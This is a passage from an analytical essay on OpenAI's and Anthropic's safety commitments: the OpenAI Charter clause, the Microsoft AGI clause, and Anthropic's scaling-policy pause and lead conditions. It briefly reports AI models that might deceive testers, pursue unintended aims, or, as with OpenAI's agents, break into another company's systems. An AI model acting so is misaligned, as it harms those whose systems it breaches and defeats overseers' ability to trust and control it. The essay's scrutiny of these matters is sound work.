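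The memorandum also leaves largely open who may change the clause. It lists six actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, including a merger and a change to the company's mission, and four that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General. Neither list includes amending the Charter.

Under the agreements, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. OpenAI justified its clause by citing the danger of a race without safety precautions, so a decision under the clause ought to count as a safety issue. If it does, directors couldn't refuse to assist a rival just because doing so would ruin the share price. But OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026.

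The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial of Musk's claims that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. He said that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but nothing in the memorandum lets it order OpenAI to assist anyone.

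The people who would make that decision have a lot to lose from it. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board when he joined in September 2026. According to the review, documents from Musk's lawsuit also showed that Altman had personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

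The nonprofit would itself lose much of its money for charitable work if OpenAI stopped competing. It owns OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion and will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part that ensures safety. A board that sees the nonprofit's job this way is unlikely to look for a rival to assist.

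### "Our principles" and a question without an answer

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist commitment is not among them. The closest statement is that Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further.

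This is a different promise, under which OpenAI and its rivals might all wait while they solve a problem together, then go back to competing. No lab has to be ahead or give up, so in some ways it suits a close race better than the 2018 clause, which depends on a single leader. But Altman gives no probability or timeframe, and OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun. When OpenAI paused some training in 2026, it did so because of the risks of its own models, not because a careful rival was ahead.

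The evidence doesn't establish Euronews's conclusion that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. In September the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it, and OpenAI hadn't announced that it was withdrawing the promise. But when OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that the five new principles guide its work, whereas under the California memorandum, the Charter has that role. OpenAI has published two sets of principles without saying which one prevails if they conflict. Altman promises in the new principles to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but doesn't explain why he left the clause out.

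In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe what it had done to prepare to carry it out. This was the sixth of eight topics that the coalition wanted OpenAI to cover in its first report on progress toward its mission. The restructuring agreements require such a report at least once a year, and the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first was due around the end of October 2026.

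OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered. No report had come out when the coalition wrote, and none seems to have come out by early December, although one could have gone largely unnoticed. OpenAI could name the people who would decide, describe the evidence they would use and say how often they look at it, without revealing any secrets or conceding that any rival had met the trigger.

### The contract clause that Microsoft negotiated away

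For years, OpenAI also had a contract that depended on AGI. Under its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so they needed a more precise definition than the Charter's. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, which is a strange test of intelligence but one that an accountant could plausibly check.

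In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By then, however, less depended on whether AGI had been reached. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI itself, which removed one way for OpenAI to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. The panel's decision still affected Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods.

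On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the rest. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes these words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and they are hard to read any other way.

A party with money at stake gave the Microsoft clause a measurable threshold and then a judge. The Charter clause has had neither in eight years, and no rival has ever had a comparable right to demand OpenAI's help. OpenAI could have created that right by signing one of its case-by-case agreements in advance with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which would have had good reason to insist on a definition and a date. But two companies that sign a clause can also agree to drop it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did,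 and the public has no say. The California memorandum is harder to escape because OpenAI can't end it without the Attorney General's written consent. The attorneys general required OpenAI to publish the Charter clause. If they had also required OpenAI to carry it out, with a named judge, the company could not have dropped it by agreement with a business partner.

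## Anthropic's founding case and the limits it set itself

Anthropic's founders knew from their work at OpenAI how quickly AI could improve. They had led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add computing power and data. In March 2023, two years after its founding, Anthropic set out its reasons for existing in *Core views on AI safety*. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. It believed that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, and that finding out would take experiments on the strongest models.

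Anthropic wrote very little in 2023 about how it would change other labs. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, asks why rivals would pay attention to the company's safety research and why the company would resist its own enormous incentives to speed up. Anthropic came closest to an answer when it suggested that developers might invest more in safety once they saw that safety work also made models more useful.

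By November 2026, influence on rivals had become central to the case. Amodei wrote that competitors could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published, that they would match its responsible practices because those practices attract the best staff, and that its public risk analyses would help society oversee AI. He calls this the race to the top and argues that, if it works, overall risk is lower "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist."

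Amodei (2026) also gives a reason for building AI that isn't about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from that September, he says that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. But if powerful AI is coming anyway, most of its benefits will come with or without Anthropic. They are a reason for having Anthropic only if it spreads them more widely or brings them sooner, and bringing AI sooner is the main harm the founding justification has to outweigh.

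The September essay also complicates the research argument. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, Anthropic can't have learned much about the worst dangers from its early models, and its first years near the frontier were mostly preparation. The research argument is much stronger for 2026, whose models Amodei considers an "almost endless gold mine of insight."

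### Three scenarios for how hard safety is

In 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios for how difficult it would be to make advanced AI safe, without claiming to know which was correct. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely good enough, and the main risks are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

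The founding justification is strongest in the intermediate scenario, because a careful lab can prevent a catastrophe there. In the optimistic scenario even careless labs would probably avoid one, and Anthropic acknowledged that the stakes of its work would be much lower. In that case it expected to speed up useful applications and perhaps help policymakers with AI's effects on society. Neither requires a company that builds frontier models because it fears them. Anthropic didn't discuss whether it should stop building them if safety turned out to be easy.

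In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic said, it would collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the response could instead be to put everyone's efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Such a halt is close to an expiry condition, since it would presumably include Anthropic's own AI development.

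### Recognising the hardest scenario

Anthropic expected to recognize the pessimistic scenario mainly by the failure of its safety techniques. But researchers can respond to any failure by looking for a better technique, and they may find one. To show that the problem has no solution, they would need either a mathematical proof or a long series of failures, and developers might build the dangerous systems before the series was long enough to convince anyone. The near-pessimistic scenario is easier to test, because researchers would only need evidence that safety research is too far behind.

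Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes extremely hard tests could be safe or could be deceiving its testers. It hoped to tell the difference through mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of the computations inside a model. It thought this would be "merely very difficult", whereas other approaches had almost no chance.

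Because the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In July 2025 Amodei said that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that people would have no way to control the technology. Even if he was right, a lack of evidence for the worst case does not meet Anthropic's standard, which required sufficient evidence against it.

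That evidence was still missing in October 2026, when the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Under its own 2023 rule, Anthropic should therefore still have been acting as though the problem might be unsolvable.

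*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher who agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. In a June 2026 text quoted in the forum post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is least certain about how the alignment problem gets solved, "or not". A 10 percent risk is compatible with the intermediate scenario, and neither statement proves that safety is impossible. But colleagues who see the same experiments can disagree about which scenario they are in, so it matters who decides, and Anthropic did not name anyone to do this in 2023.

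Anthropic has sounded a kind of alarm without concluding that the worst case is true. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily suspend AI development. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and he called for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting, so evidently he either didn't think the near-pessimistic scenario had arrived or no longer thought it called for a halt.

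An alarm also has to be believed. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. That is unfair to employees who are frightened, but this suspicion is a real weakness in the plan for the pessimistic scenario. A company that sells AI would have to persuade governments that AI is too dangerous to build, and some of them would suspect a commercial motive whatever it said. The warning would be much more credible if outsiders could check the evidence themselves.

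### "We would stop"

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the plainest expiry condition that any of Anthropic's leaders has published. It fits the founding justification, because if nobody can build powerful AI safely, there is nothing to gain by building it before an authoritarian state does.

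The six questions show how much Amodei left open, and how his sentence compares with what Anthropic wrote in 2023.

| Question | The pessimistic scenarios (2023) | "We would stop" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which premise does it test? | That careful builders can make AI safe | The same |
| What threshold? | Safety is "essentially unsolvable", or nearly so | Anthropic no longer believes that safe AI is possible |
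| Who judges, on what evidence? | No judge; failed safety techniques are a key sign | Anthropic, on evidence it doesn't specify |
| When is the review? | Always under review, with no date | No date |
| What follows? | Anthropic warns the world, or perhaps joins a halt | Anthropic stops, though it could mean training, releases or both |
| Who may change it? | No rule | No rule |

The biggest problem with this condition is the word "possible". Someone who thinks humanity has a 5 percent chance of building AI safely still believes it is possible, and could keep building while expecting a disaster. Amodei almost certainly doesn't mean that, since he also writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. But then the condition needs a number, such as the highest probability of catastrophe at which Anthropic would continue, and somebody other than Anthropic's leaders to estimate the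 actual probability.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticises the company for what it does before any such point. So8res is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But the post argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. On this view, a lab that believes it is trapped in a race should work hard to end the race, and a promise to stop in the worst case isn't enough.

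### The disputed limit on advancing the frontier

Anthropic's early supporters often believed it had also ruled out pushing the frontier forward. Its published position was narrower. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities.

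Anthropic also wrote that it had trained Claude, its first model, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller. Anthropic was describing one decision and made no promise about later models, but a reader could reasonably infer a policy of not releasing a model that was well ahead of everyone else's.

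Amodei encouraged that inference on a podcast, where he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

In private, Amodei seems to have gone further. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from him that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Gwern recalled getting a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. In Gwern's account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. These recollections became public after the dispute began, and no written promise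 has come to light. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* itself describes the idea as Anthropic's "vibe" around 2022 and "not a hard public commitment".

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, announcing that it "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks" (quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*).

Critics called this a broken promise. Some accept that Anthropic never published a promise but still blame it, because it gained money, staff and goodwill from people who believed it would hold back. One participant distinguishes staff who spread the belief knowingly, staff who noticed it and let it stand because it helped them, and staff who never realised how common it was. Critics also point to a leaked investor pitch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.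 It is hard to see how a company that planned to stay in second place could offer this as a reason to invest. Gwern thought the pitch and the plan could be compatible, since a lab might build an unbeatable model and keep it in reserve.

Hubinger, who joined Anthropic after the period in question, gave the main reply in *Anthropic AI made the right call*. Hubinger wrote that staff had certainly talked about timing releases carefully, but "these were not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", which people exaggerated as they repeated them. Hubinger had spoken regularly with senior staff before joining and never heard them make such a promise. Others doubted that Opus had advanced the frontier much, since it was roughly comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and OpenAI presumably had something better in development.

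The original post defended the release on its merits. If OpenAI alone has the best model, investors expect it to charge high prices, so they give it their money. If several labs have comparable models, investors split their money and expect lower profits, so OpenAI has less to spend on the race. This assumes total investment stays about the same, but a second successful lab might also convince investors that the whole field is worth more.

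Another defence is that circumstances changed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still unreleased, and set off a boom. Amodei later said on a podcast that Anthropic had not caused this acceleration but did a lot to stay on the frontier once it had happened. The episode supports the premise that others will build AI anyway, because Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the boom. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the company's limits to the adequacy of its safeguards rather than to its position relative to rivals.

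The evidence suggests that Anthropic had an informal policy of restraint in 2022, that Amodei described it to at least two influential people in terms they took as firm, and that the company dropped it without an announcement. The evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a promise to the public. Two people with different interests reported much the same thing, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though both may have heard more certainty than Amodei intended. Anthropic could have avoided most of the dispute by stating publicly in 2023 that it no longer objected to releasing the best model.

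By 2026 Anthropic was clearly more than a reluctant follower. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) describes it as one of the most aggressive companies at scaling up frontier models. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of the company, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Among them were that Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, had a team designing its own chips, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these activities were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing.

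Anthropic still holds models back. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that the company delayed its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. But its reason for doing so has changed. In 2022, Anthropic was partly concerned that a release would stir up competition. With Mythos, it was concerned about what people could do with the model, so it would presumably sell a model that was far ahead of its rivals but had good safeguards.

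### Why Anthropic wants to be in front

Amodei explains the change by saying that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He told Calvin he had learned this lesson repeatedly. It makes sense that a rival would sooner copy a company that is beating it than one that is failing. A safety practice also looks more compatible with commercial success if the most successful lab has adopted it.

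But leading also speeds up the field, as he concedes, because rivals respond to a stronger model by spending more and working faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its competitors into both, one toward better safety and the other toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate. If so, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the whole industry. Someone who thinks those practices are nearly good enough could reasonably accept the faster pace in order to spread them.

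Anthropic has also been inconsistent about how much it needs the lead. In 2023 it argued only that safety researchers must not be stuck far behind. According to Calvin's list, the company commented after the White House accord in September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that this could have been handled better, and in November he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

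It is therefore useful to compare leading with following closely, as well as with not existing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic is 20 percent. If Anthropic leads, rivals copy enough of its practices to cut the risk by a fifth, to 16 percent, but the faster race raises it by a quarter, back to 20 percent. If Anthropic follows closely, copying cuts the risk by less, to 17 percent, but the extra speed raises it by only a twentieth, to about 18 percent. In this example, following closely lowers the risk, while leading leaves it unchanged. Different numbers could favour leading, and Anthropic hasn't published any such estimates.

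The size of the lead also matters. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that the company's conduct shows it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for safety research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would accept the downsides of racing for first place and gain very little time for safety research, although it might keep the reputation that makes rivals copy it.

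### Which practices rivals have copied

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind in September 2023, and that other leading companies then released their own versions. This order fits Amodei's account. CA23 criticizes Anthropic's strategy but says the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

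Dubach replies that Anthropic didn't necessarily cause other labs to adopt similar policies, because all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government that wants safety policies can point to one that already exists. Even if rivals copied Anthropic, writing a policy costs little compared with delaying a profitable model, so this example doesn't show that they would copy an expensive practice.

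In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for other companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House accord later that month. Amodei says the accord advocates similar steps across the industry. But it is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it more generally as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also signed at the request of a president whose goodwill they all wanted, so they may have been following Anthropic, the White House or both.

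Rivals can also become more careful because something goes wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had affected him "viscerally". Anthropic's example may have had nothing to do with the pause. If every cautious act by a rival counted as a success for the race to the top, the premise would be impossible to disprove.

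At least one competitor has moved away from Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on advanced chips sold to China, while Anthropic continued to support them. Competitors might also copy Anthropic's bad practices as well as its good ones. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker compliance framework that does not restrict how it uses its models internally. If rivals watch Anthropic as closely as Amodei believes, they could take this as permission to do the same.

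Amodei's own evidence comes from recruitment. He says that rivals almost always become more interested in a safety practice after a few recruits tell them they chose their employer because of it. This is plausible, and he is well placed to see it, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

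Anthropic could test the claim by publishing a list of its costly practices, with the date it adopted each one and the dates when candidates mentioned them to other companies. It presumably already has these records. Outsiders could then see which rivals adopted the same practice, how long they took, and whether a law or an accident came first. Delaying a powerful model for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would belong on the list because it costs a lot of revenue. If rivals with equally dangerous models released them immediately, or if no major rival matched any new costly practice for two years except under legal pressure, that would be strong evidence that copying had stopped. Anthropic would then have no race to the top to offset the way its lead speeds up AI development.

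## Anthropic's pause commitment and the lead condition that replaced it

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with three narrower ones that depend on its competitors. One of them comes close to an expiry condition, because it requires Anthropic, if it is far enough ahead, to slow down until it can show that the risk is contained.

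### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. As GovAI explains, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still included this promise. Anthropic described that policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

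Suppose a new model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's engineers needed eight months to build protections against misuse and theft. Under the pause commitment, Anthropic would have had to wait that long, even if a competitor released an equally dangerous model after two months. The commitment set only a capability threshold, but as a side effect it could have caused Anthropic to fall behind the frontier.

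The promise always had exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments first. The October 2024 version added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

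Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also grants that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. Both points are fair, but the footnote let Anthropic relax the policy only if a less careful rival was at or near the threshold. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed the general promise without waiting for that condition to be met.

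### The reasoning behind the 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The new policy took effect two weeks later. Anthropic (2026) presented it as keeping what had worked over more than two years and improving what hadn't.

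Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which one party can't get a good result by behaving well alone. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The new version argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while developers with weak protections carried on.

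This applies the founding justification to a pause, and it is in tension with the race to the top. Amodei says that rivals often match Anthropic's responsible practices, but the policy assumes that they wouldn't match a pause. Both could be true if rivals copy only the practices that are easy to adopt, but then Anthropic should claim less for the race to the top.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The quoted words could mean that no careful developer had yet paused alone, which would be uninformative, since a developer with a promise like Anthropic's might not have needed to pause yet. They could also mean that no careless developer was in a position to take advantage of a pause, in which case Anthropic gave up its promise because of a forecast. There is a reasonable case for giving up such a promise early,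 before anyone knows whether it will soon apply, but Anthropic had just said that it was struggling to rule out a threshold, so this wasn't very early.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

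The Risk Reports come close to reviewing the founding justification. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry but defends going ahead partly because other companies' systems would pose the danger anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also set out "the benefits, if any" of continuing to advance the frontier, including benefits to its mission. If the argument about other companies plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the directors. The words "if any" allow for there being no benefits, but the policy doesn't say what the company would do in that case.

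### What "highly capable" means

The promises to delay in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and development. In February 2026, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling overall progress. In April, Anthropic said it meant overall progress.

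Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

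Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used to train a model normally grows threefold in a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means achieving two years' gain in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which would normally take three years.

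Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their work would have to speed up by even more. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for easy discoveries running out, and reaches a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold.

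Whether Anthropic had reached this point was disputed for much of 2026. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed it. In early November, Cotra, a METR employee who did not see the confidential evidence, concluded that Anthropic had now crossed it.

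On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in a technical document that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

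Anthropic can meet the threshold through the pace of its research, but "highly capable" in Appendix A describes a model, and the company could say that it doesn't have such a model yet. However, the appendix also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a finding based on future models seems to fit those words, although Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind or when it expects them. The first half of the trigger for the lead condition has therefore probably been met since November 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it has checked the second half, which is about its rivals.

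### Appendix A, row by row

Anthropic calls the commitments in Appendix A "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. The three rows have the same wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.0.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence | Action | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and no competitor will soon do so | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
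| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed | Anthropic has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same effort or cost, or less | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it | None needed, since Anthropic needn't delay |

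When Anthropic is in the lead, the "strong argument" it needs is very demanding. For models this capable, Anthropic recommends showing, among other things, that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious employees with the highest access could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. It also recommends showing that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Showing all this could take years, so a delay would probably end because Anthropic had lost its lead.

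It takes more evidence to start the delay than to end it. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it may continue as soon as it stops believing it has a lead. An unconfirmed report about a rival's secret model could be enough to change that belief. If Anthropic instead had to keep waiting until it could prove that a rival had caught up, it might be behind by then.

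The promise to match careful competitors applies only if "all" the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Suppose four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of having such measures. The chance that all four do is 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they do, so a single competitor that keeps its safeguards secret could release Anthropic from the promise.

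If the promise does apply, Anthropic has to delay only if it is less careful than its competitors. But if every lab near the frontier can contain catastrophic risk, Anthropic has much less reason to be there. In that situation, its policy requires it to match the other labs' level of care, but not to consider whether the world needs another careful lab.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. This is consistent with the founding justification, because Anthropic thinks its presence does the most good in that situation. That is also when keeping the 2023 promise would have required the greatest sacrifice.

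General upleveling covers safeguards for any model, not just highly capable ones, and can put Anthropic in the position of following competitors in its own "race to the top." If Google built a better system for catching misuse, Anthropic would have to try to match it, as long as doing so cost no more than it had cost Google. The commitment therefore excludes safeguards that Google could afford because of its size but that would cost Anthropic more.

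### Leads of one, three and twelve months

Anthropic doesn't say how long a "significant lead" is or how many months count as "soon". Suppose it finishes a highly capable model but needs six more months to show that catastrophic risk is contained. Its nearest rival keeps working at the same speed, so each month of delay shortens Anthropic's lead by a month. For simplicity, assume that one cutoff defines both terms, and that Anthropic has to delay only while its lead is longer than the cutoff. The table shows how long it would have to wait.

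| Lead over the nearest rival | Any lead counts | Cutoff of two months | Cutoff of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | One month | No delay | No delay |
| Three months | Three months | One month | No delay |
| Twelve months | Six months | Six months | Six months |

With a lead of one or three months, Anthropic would go ahead before finishing the safety work, whatever cutoff defines "significant", because the delay can't be longer than the lead. Only the twelve-month lead gives it enough time.

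If the leading American labs are usually no more than a few months apart, the condition can rarely require more than a short delay. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, expects the lead to be less than a month. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If he is right, Anthropic will struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, so the delay may never begin.

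The delays are also short compared with what people think is needed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Even if a lead of any size counted, Anthropic would need to be twelve months ahead to gain one extra year on its own.

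These calculations could be too pessimistic. If rivals slow down too, the lead shrinks more slowly or not at all, and Anthropic can wait longer. A lead of the same length also represents more progress when research is faster. If AI research now moves twice as fast as before, a rival three months behind lacks what used to be six months of progress. Anthropic could reasonably call that lead significant, but the policy doesn't specify whether a lead is measured in time or in capability.

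### How the lead condition compares with the old promise

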